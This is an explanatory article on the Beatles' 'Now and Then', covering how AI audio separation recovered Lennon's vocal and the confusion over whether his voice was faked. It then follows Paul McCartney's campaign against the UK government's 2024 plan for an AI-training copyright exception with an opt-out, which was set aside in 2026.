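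McCartney, Martin and Ben Foster wrote a string arrangement and recorded it in Los Angeles in the spring of 2022. To keep the project secret, they told the players the arrangement was for a McCartney solo record. Martin brought in 23 string players but found the sound "too posh" for the Beatles, according to Tidal's *The Legend of the Last Beatles Song*, so he used the full section only during the guitar solo. He also spliced in backing vocals from the tapes of "Eleanor Rigby", "Here, There and Everywhere" and "Because", without using AI.

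McCartney also added some words to the song and cut a section before the chorus that he thought rambled, which made the record almost a minute shorter than the demo. All four Beatles received writing credits. The copyright notice named Ono, Harrison's estate, Starr's company and McCartney's company, MPL, so this time he had not signed his share away to an outside publisher.

The single came out on 2 November 2023, paired with "Love Me Do", and reached number one in Britain eight days later. It was the Beatles' first British number one since 1969, and no act had ever gone so long between British number ones. In the United States it reached number seven. Most critics praised it, although *Pitchfork*'s reviewer thought it the weakest of the three singles made from Lennon's demos. In 2025 it won the Grammy Award for Best Rock Performance and was nominated for Record of the Year at the Grammys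 and Song of the Year at the Brit Awards.

### The BBC interview

McCartney first told the public about the record on 13 June 2023, on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme (transcribed in the Paul McCartney Project's *Interview for Today*, 2023). He was showing the presenter Martha Kearney around an exhibition of his 1960s photographs. AI came up only near the end, when Kearney asked what he thought of efforts to use it to recreate the early Beatles, by making his own voice sound younger and "bringing those voices back from the grave". She did not ask about cleaning up old tapes.

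McCartney said he didn't hear much AI-generated music because he wasn't on the internet a lot. But people had told him about a track where Lennon seemed to sing one of McCartney's songs, which he said was "just AI". He called this "kind of scary, but exciting because it's the future".

Then he said he had been able to use "that kind of thing" himself. He described how Jackson's team could tell the machine which sound was the voice and which was the guitar, and then tell it to remove the guitar. He said Jackson had done this for *Get Back* with a "ropey little bit of cassette" of Lennon at a piano. He seems to have mixed up the film and "Now and Then", since the film's sound came mostly from the crew's own tapes and his description of the cassette seems to fit the song's demo.

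In 2023, McCartney said AI had made it possible to get Lennon's voice "pure" for what he called the last Beatles record, which he did not name. They could then mix the record as they normally would, he said. He said AI had a good side and a scary side, and "we'll just have to see where that leads". His good example was recovering something Lennon had sung, while the scary one was using AI to make Lennon seem to sing a song he hadn't. He drew a similar contrast between good and bad uses of AI in 2025.

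### The confusion, and McCartney's correction

McCartney described the software fairly well, but he had gone straight from discussing fake Lennon vocals to discussing a real one, and called both AI. Some of the coverage distinguished the two. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) said in its first sentence that AI had extracted Lennon's voice from an old demo. But a CNN report carried by WHDH, a Boston television station, opened with AI being used to "resurrect" the voices of Lennon and Harrison before turning to the new record. Gore (2023), writing for Euronews, began with AI "raising the voices of the dead". A reader who saw only the headline or the first few lines could easily have expected a synthetic Lennon vocal. Complete Music Update (2023), a music trade publication, observed that the mere mention of AI now made people think of dead pop stars recording new vocals.

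A Twitter user asked Sean Lennon why McCartney was "turning John Lennon into an AI model". Sean replied on 17 June that this was not happening and that they had only cleaned the noise from the vocal. According to The Music, which quoted his reply, he added that engineers had always had ways to do this, but AI did it better because it learned what the vocal was and could remove everything else.

McCartney followed on 22 June with a tweet, reported by The Independent, saying that he had seen "some confusion and speculation" and that "nothing has been artificially or synthetically created". He wrote that he and his bandmates all played on the record, and that they had cleaned up some existing recordings, which people had been doing for years. Starr later told *Rolling Stone* that the Beatles would "never" fake Lennon's voice.

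The belief that AI had created Lennon's voice persisted, and after the Grammy win in 2025, Martin was still explaining that the software had not generated anything. For MusicRadar's *AI is not creating John's voice*, he played the demo's separated tracks on video to show where the voice came from.

### Should they have finished it?

Some objections to the record did not depend on a fake voice. AARP's *The Case Against Resurrecting Deceased Celebrities via AI*, an opinion piece written before the release, said the plan should "send shudders through any true fan" and asked why the surviving Beatles couldn't let it be. Lennon had not finished the song or chosen to release it, and he could not object to what McCartney did with it. This is a fair worry, but it applies just as well to "Free as a Bird", which the others completed in the 1990s without AI.

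The usual reply is that both families agreed. Ono had handed over the tape, and Sean Lennon, who looks after his father's estate, helped with the project and called the result "incredibly touching". Olivia Harrison said that her husband had stopped work on the song in 1995 because of the technical problems, and that she and their son Dhani knew he would have joined in "whole-heartedly" if he had been alive. The families were the right people to ask, but they stood to earn from the record and could only say what they believed the two men would have wanted.

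In Harrison's case, there is some evidence on the other side. He had complained about the poor sound, which better software could fix, but he had also said he "didn't think it was much of a song". Martin, however, believed that Harrison had disliked the recording and not the song.

McCartney's cuts are harder to defend using the tape, because Lennon did sing the missing section. Ben Lindbergh of *The Ringer* was disappointed to lose it and found the shorter version more repetitive. McCartney said he had asked himself what he would have suggested if Lennon had been working with him, and that he thought Lennon would have been fine with it. He admitted he would never know, but considered his guess the best available. Lennon could no longer disagree, but McCartney had good grounds for saying so after writing with him for more than a decade.

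Jackson's music video went further than the record in bringing back the dead Beatles. He placed Lennon and Harrison, as they looked in 1967, beside McCartney and Starr in the present day. Some viewers found it moving, but Sam Adams of *Slate* called it "an abomination".

Martin told MusicRadar that artists should approve any use of technology on their recordings, and that deepfaking someone without permission was very dangerous. Lennon never approved "Now and Then", so by a strict reading of that rule, Martin should not have worked on it. The record meets the rule only if an artist's heirs can approve on his behalf.

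## Why did McCartney oppose the UK's plan on AI and copyright, and what came of it?

McCartney feared that AI companies would profit from songs without paying the people who wrote them, and that young writers would suffer most. In December 2024 the British government proposed to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners objected. Most people who responded to its consultation rejected the idea, and in March 2026 the government stopped calling it the preferred choice. But it has not ruled the idea out or passed a law in its place.

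### The plan and its alternatives

In *AI training*, a system learns from a large body of examples. A music generator, for instance, learns from many recordings which notes, words and sounds tend to go together. Its developer normally has to copy the recordings first, which usually requires the copyright owner's permission. A *text and data mining exception* allows copying for computer analysis without that permission. Britain already had one for non-commercial purposes, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, but it did not cover companies that train AI to make money.

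The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a consultation paper of 17 December, offered four options:

| Option | When a developer could train on a song | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Disputed, as now | Both sides stay uncertain |
| Require a licence in all cases | Only with the owner's permission, even if the training took place abroad | Owners gain control, but AI companies may avoid Britain |
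| Broad exception | Always, without permission or payment | Developers gain, but owners lose control and income |
| Exception with an opt-out | Unless the owner had reserved the right to refuse | Preferred, as a balance between the two sides |

For a songwriter who owns her song and puts a recording of it on her own website, the opt-out would have worked like this:

1. An AI developer finds the recording. The exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, but that includes anything she has made freely available online.
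2. If she has done nothing, the developer may copy the song for training, even for profit, and owes her nothing.
3. To prevent this, she adds a notice that software can read. She could put it in her site's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid, or in the data attached to the recording.
4. The developer then needs a licence, so she can refuse or ask for money. If the developer copies the song anyway, it infringes her copyright.
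5. The developer also has to disclose information about its training material, which should help her find out whether it used her song.

The government said it would not introduce the exception without the disclosure rules and workable ways to opt out. It modelled the plan on the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. McCartney had lobbied for that directive in 2018 because of its rules on sites such as YouTube, but the final version also contained an exception much like the one he opposed in Britain.

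### The case for an exception

The government's main argument was that the existing law helped nobody. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so a company that trains its AI in the United States does not need permission under British law. According to the consultation paper, leading developers were already training abroad for this reason. Smaller British companies could not easily do the same. This limit on British law also affected Getty Images when it sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

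The government hoped that clear rules would bring some of this work to Britain, where owners could at least opt out and sell licences. It expected owners to reserve their most valuable works and developers to use much of the rest for free. It also thought that if a licence were required in all cases, companies might stay away, some of the best AI models might not be available in Britain, and owners might not sell many more licences.

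AI developers also wanted an exception for practical reasons. They told the government they struggled to get enough data to train large models in Britain, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*. They said copyright might also hold back products that other companies build on those models. A large model is trained on billions of works, and no company can negotiate separately with every owner. Requiring licences could therefore favour the richest companies, which can afford big deals with record companies and publishers.

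Developers can also argue on principle that training takes no more from a song than a young musician does by studying it. Copyright protects the way a writer expresses something, not the underlying facts or ideas, and a model turns what it learns into statistical patterns. If the model then produces a substantial part of "Yesterday", that output may still infringe copyright, even if the law makes an exception for training.

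The comparison with a student has limits, since a student does not copy millions of recordings or produce songs on an industrial scale. Collective licences could solve part of the practical problem, as they do for radio stations, which buy permission to play millions of songs at once from societies such as PRS instead of negotiating with every songwriter. It is also unclear why a company that can train in America without opt-outs would move to Britain to deal with them. Some people in the AI and research sectors raised this objection, telling the government that its plan was stricter than the rules in rival countries.

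### What McCartney did

McCartney first spoke out a week before the consultation opened. In a statement that *The Guardian* published on 10 December 2024, he said AI "could just take over" and wipe out careers for young composers and writers. The Paul McCartney Project's *Paul McCartney issues a statement regarding the risks AI poses* (2024) reproduces the statement, which does not mention copyright. TechRadar's *Paul McCartney cautions against AI in music* linked it to the government's plan.

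McCartney addressed the plan in a January 2025 interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg. According to the BBC's *Don't let AI rip off artists*, he recalled that he and his friends in Liverpool had found a job they loved that "also paid the bills". Now, he said, young people could write a beautiful song and not own it, and anyone could "just rip it off". Somebody was getting the money, "so why shouldn't it be the guy who sat down and wrote Yesterday?" He told ministers, "You're supposed to protect us. That's your job." But he also called AI "great", citing its use in cleaning up Lennon's cassette for "Now and Then".

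The government replied that it wanted to give artists "real control" and help them license their work. LBC's *AI could rip off artists, Sir Paul McCartney warns* reported that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had already said artists should be able to know how AI companies use their work and seek fair payment. Both sides said publicly that artists should have a say, but they disagreed about whether AI companies should have to ask first or artists should have to object.

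McCartney and 33 others signed a letter to *The Times* that called the plan a "wholesale giveaway" to technology companies and said it would especially harm new and young artists. The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney co-signs letter demanding creative copyright against AI* (2025) dates the letter to 25 February, the day the consultation closed. Simon Le Bon, whose band Duran Duran had lost its case over its American copyrights, also signed. The signatories did not mention that owners could opt out. They asked the government to accept amendments that Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, had proposed to a data bill.

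In May, McCartney joined more than 400 artists in a letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, supporting a new version of Kidron's amendment, which would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. Songwriters who cannot find out whether a company has copied their songs have little chance of suing it or selling it a licence. Bloomberg Law's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025) quotes the artists' warning that they would lose future income if they gave their work away to "a handful of powerful overseas tech companies".

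Fortune (2025) reported that the Lords passed the amendment by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May. It described the opt-out as part of the bill, but the government had only proposed it in the consultation. Kidron and her supporters were using the bill to force the government to act. Ministers had the amendment removed within days. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI and copyright* (2025) explains that they cited financial privilege, the Commons' right to the final say on public money. The data minister, Chris Bryant, said that fair payment needed further consultation and that an amendment to this bill could not settle it.

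McCartney next protested with a nearly silent recording. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians had released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its track titles together read "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies", and the album reached number 38 in the British charts. McCartney contributed "Bonus Track", a recording of an empty studio lasting 2 minutes and 45 seconds, to the vinyl edition released on 8 December. *Paul joins music industry protest against AI with silent song release* (2025), a statement on his website, says the empty rooms represented the damage the musicians expected to their livelihoods.

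### Does his argument hold up?

In the BBC interview, McCartney conflated two problems. Young writers usually lose ownership of their songs by signing them over to a publisher, as he did. An AI company that copies a song under a copyright exception does not become its owner, and the writer can still sell or license it. CBS News' *Paul McCartney says he fears AI will rip off artists* also quotes him complaining in the interview about who gets the money from streaming, a third problem, which he had campaigned about in 2021. Changing the rules on AI training would not give writers better publishing contracts or a larger share of streaming income.

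McCartney's claim that AI will cost songwriters money is plausible, and it covers two different losses. An AI company might use a song without paying for a licence it would otherwise have bought. Listeners might also play AI-generated songs instead of human ones. Suppose a streaming service divides £100 among songs according to how often people play them. If AI songs get 10% of the plays, the human songwriters and performers share £90 instead of £100. They lose that £10 even if the AI company paid for every song it used in training. Requiring licences would give some of them new income to set against the loss, and might make AI music more expensive to produce, but it would not stop the competition that McCartney warned about in December 2024.

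There is little direct evidence of how large either loss has been. The British music industry contributed a record £8.4 billion to the economy in 2025 (Auburn, 2026, *UK Music Urges Government Action on AI, Brexit and Funding*), so AI had evidently not stopped the industry as a whole from growing. But that figure does not show what songwriters earned, and beginners could be losing work while large companies and established stars do well.

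McCartney then argued that, without protection, Britain would lose its creative artists. Some people write songs without expecting to be paid, as he did at fourteen, and AI tools may encourage more of them to make music. His argument is stronger for people who hope to write full-time, since they need an income. It is also stronger for future songs than for old ones, because payment for AI training cannot encourage anyone to write a song that already exists, such as "Yesterday". In 2006, Andrew Gowers made much the same objection to longer copyright on recordings.

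McCartney had a good case for asking the government to protect artists. By the government's own account, a company training AI in Britain already needed a licence unless an exception applied, so he was asking ministers to keep an existing right, which is a more modest request than asking for a new one. The government also has to consider the researchers, businesses and members of the public who might benefit from AI, but their interests don't explain why songwriters should supply the material for free.

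The strongest objection to the plan was that opting out would not work, and others made it more clearly than McCartney did. Critics told the BBC that individual artists could not notify thousands of AI companies or monitor the whole internet. Tom Kiehl, who runs the trade body UK Music, said there was no evidence that artists could opt out effectively.

The government had admitted much of this in the consultation paper. AI developers generally respect robots.txt, but it applies to a whole site rather than individual songs, and only the site's operator can change it. A songwriter could block AI crawlers from her own website, but they could still copy her song from a fan's page or a lyrics site. "Yesterday" would be especially hard to protect because so many other singers have recorded it. The government suggested that a notice on one copy might have to cover other copies too, and asked how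 developers should handle this. It promised to wait for better tools, which was reasonable, but it was still asking artists to accept an opt-out that nobody had yet shown could work.

### Who would be paid for "Yesterday"?

If AI companies had to buy licences, they would not normally buy them from McCartney. Sony owns the copyright in the song "Yesterday", at least outside the United States, and Universal controls the Beatles' recording of it, having bought most of EMI's record business in 2012. A company that wanted to train on the recording would need permission from both.

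If it paid £1,000, half for the recording and half for the song, Universal would receive £500 and owe the Beatles whatever their recording contract provides. Sony would receive the other £500. If Sony shared this like the royalties in the earlier examples, it would keep £250 and pay £125 each to McCartney and Lennon's estate. So, in answer to McCartney's question, both the publisher and the writers could be paid, but the publisher would collect the money first.

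An AI company is unlikely to pay that much for one song, however famous. If it paid £100 million for 100 million recordings and divided the money equally, "Yesterday" would earn £1, and McCartney's share as a writer would be about 12p. Paying more for popular songs would help him but leave less for the young writers he wanted to protect.

The consultation paper points out that the right to opt out will often belong to the company that holds a writer's rights. Sony could therefore license "Yesterday" for AI training against McCartney's wishes unless his contract prevented it, much as Michael Jackson licensed "Revolution" to Nike. McCartney and Sony might also disagree about how to divide the fee, because his contracts from the 1960s could not have mentioned AI. McCartney's company, MPL, would decide for the songs it owns.

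Musicians have begun to challenge the companies that make these deals. Houghton's *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (2026) reported that artists' and songwriters' groups demanded in June 2026 that AI deals require musicians' consent. That October the American Federation of Musicians, a union, launched a campaign to let musicians refuse AI training on their recordings and get a direct share of the income. *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026), a post on the artists' campaigning blog The Trichordist, argues that the companies that own copyrights often did not do the work that made the copyrights valuable.

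### The government's retreat

The Lords and the Commons sent the data bill back and forth until they reached a compromise. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*, the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an assessment of the economic effects of all four options, by 18 March 2026. It did not require AI companies to disclose anything.

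The government received 11,520 responses to its consultation. Among those who answered through its online form, about 3% supported the opt-out, while 88% wanted to require licences in all cases. These figures show that the plan had little support among the people it was supposed to help, but they don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and many used template letters from campaign groups.

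On 18 March 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced that ministers had listened to the critics and that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Designing Buildings' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers cited strong opposition as one reason for the change. They also admitted they did not know whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to Britain, though the expected investment had been a large part of the case for the plan.

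Lawyers at Osborne Clarke noted that every option was still open, and those at Addleshaw Goddard called the report a "pause and reset". Britain still has the unclear law that ministers said in 2024 "cannot continue". McCartney and his allies have for now stopped the change they feared, but they have not won the disclosure rules they wanted.

The government instead announced further steps, including a review of how artists can control the use of their work online. It also planned a consultation on *digital replicas*, AI copies of a person's voice or appearance, like the fake Lennon vocal that McCartney found "scary" in 2023. The government replied to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, on 27 August 2026. It said it was still considering whether to make AI companies disclose what they train on, and repeated that it would not change copyright law until it was confident the changes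 would work.

On 13 October 2026, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, which had been due that summer, would start. She wanted answers by 30 October, but no reply appears to have been published by early December. On 30 November, The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reported that actors were demanding urgent action on AI copies of themselves. One of them, Ian McKellen, had signed the May 2025 letter with McCartney.

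### Did McCartney make a difference?

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (October 2026) said Britain had dropped the plan after McCartney and Elton John fought it. The timing is right, but it does not prove that either of them changed ministers' minds. McCartney's interview made news in Britain and America and drew a reply from the government, so he certainly helped publicise the issue. But the May letter did not stop ministers from removing Kidron's amendment.

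The government might well have retreated without him. An earlier government had proposed a broader exception in 2022, with no opt-out for copyright owners, and dropped it after they objected. Dinenage, who supports the artists, said in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that she had heard concern from many more people than just stars like McCartney. In their March report, ministers cited the thousands of responses and the weak economic evidence, and no minister has publicly said that McCartney persuaded them.
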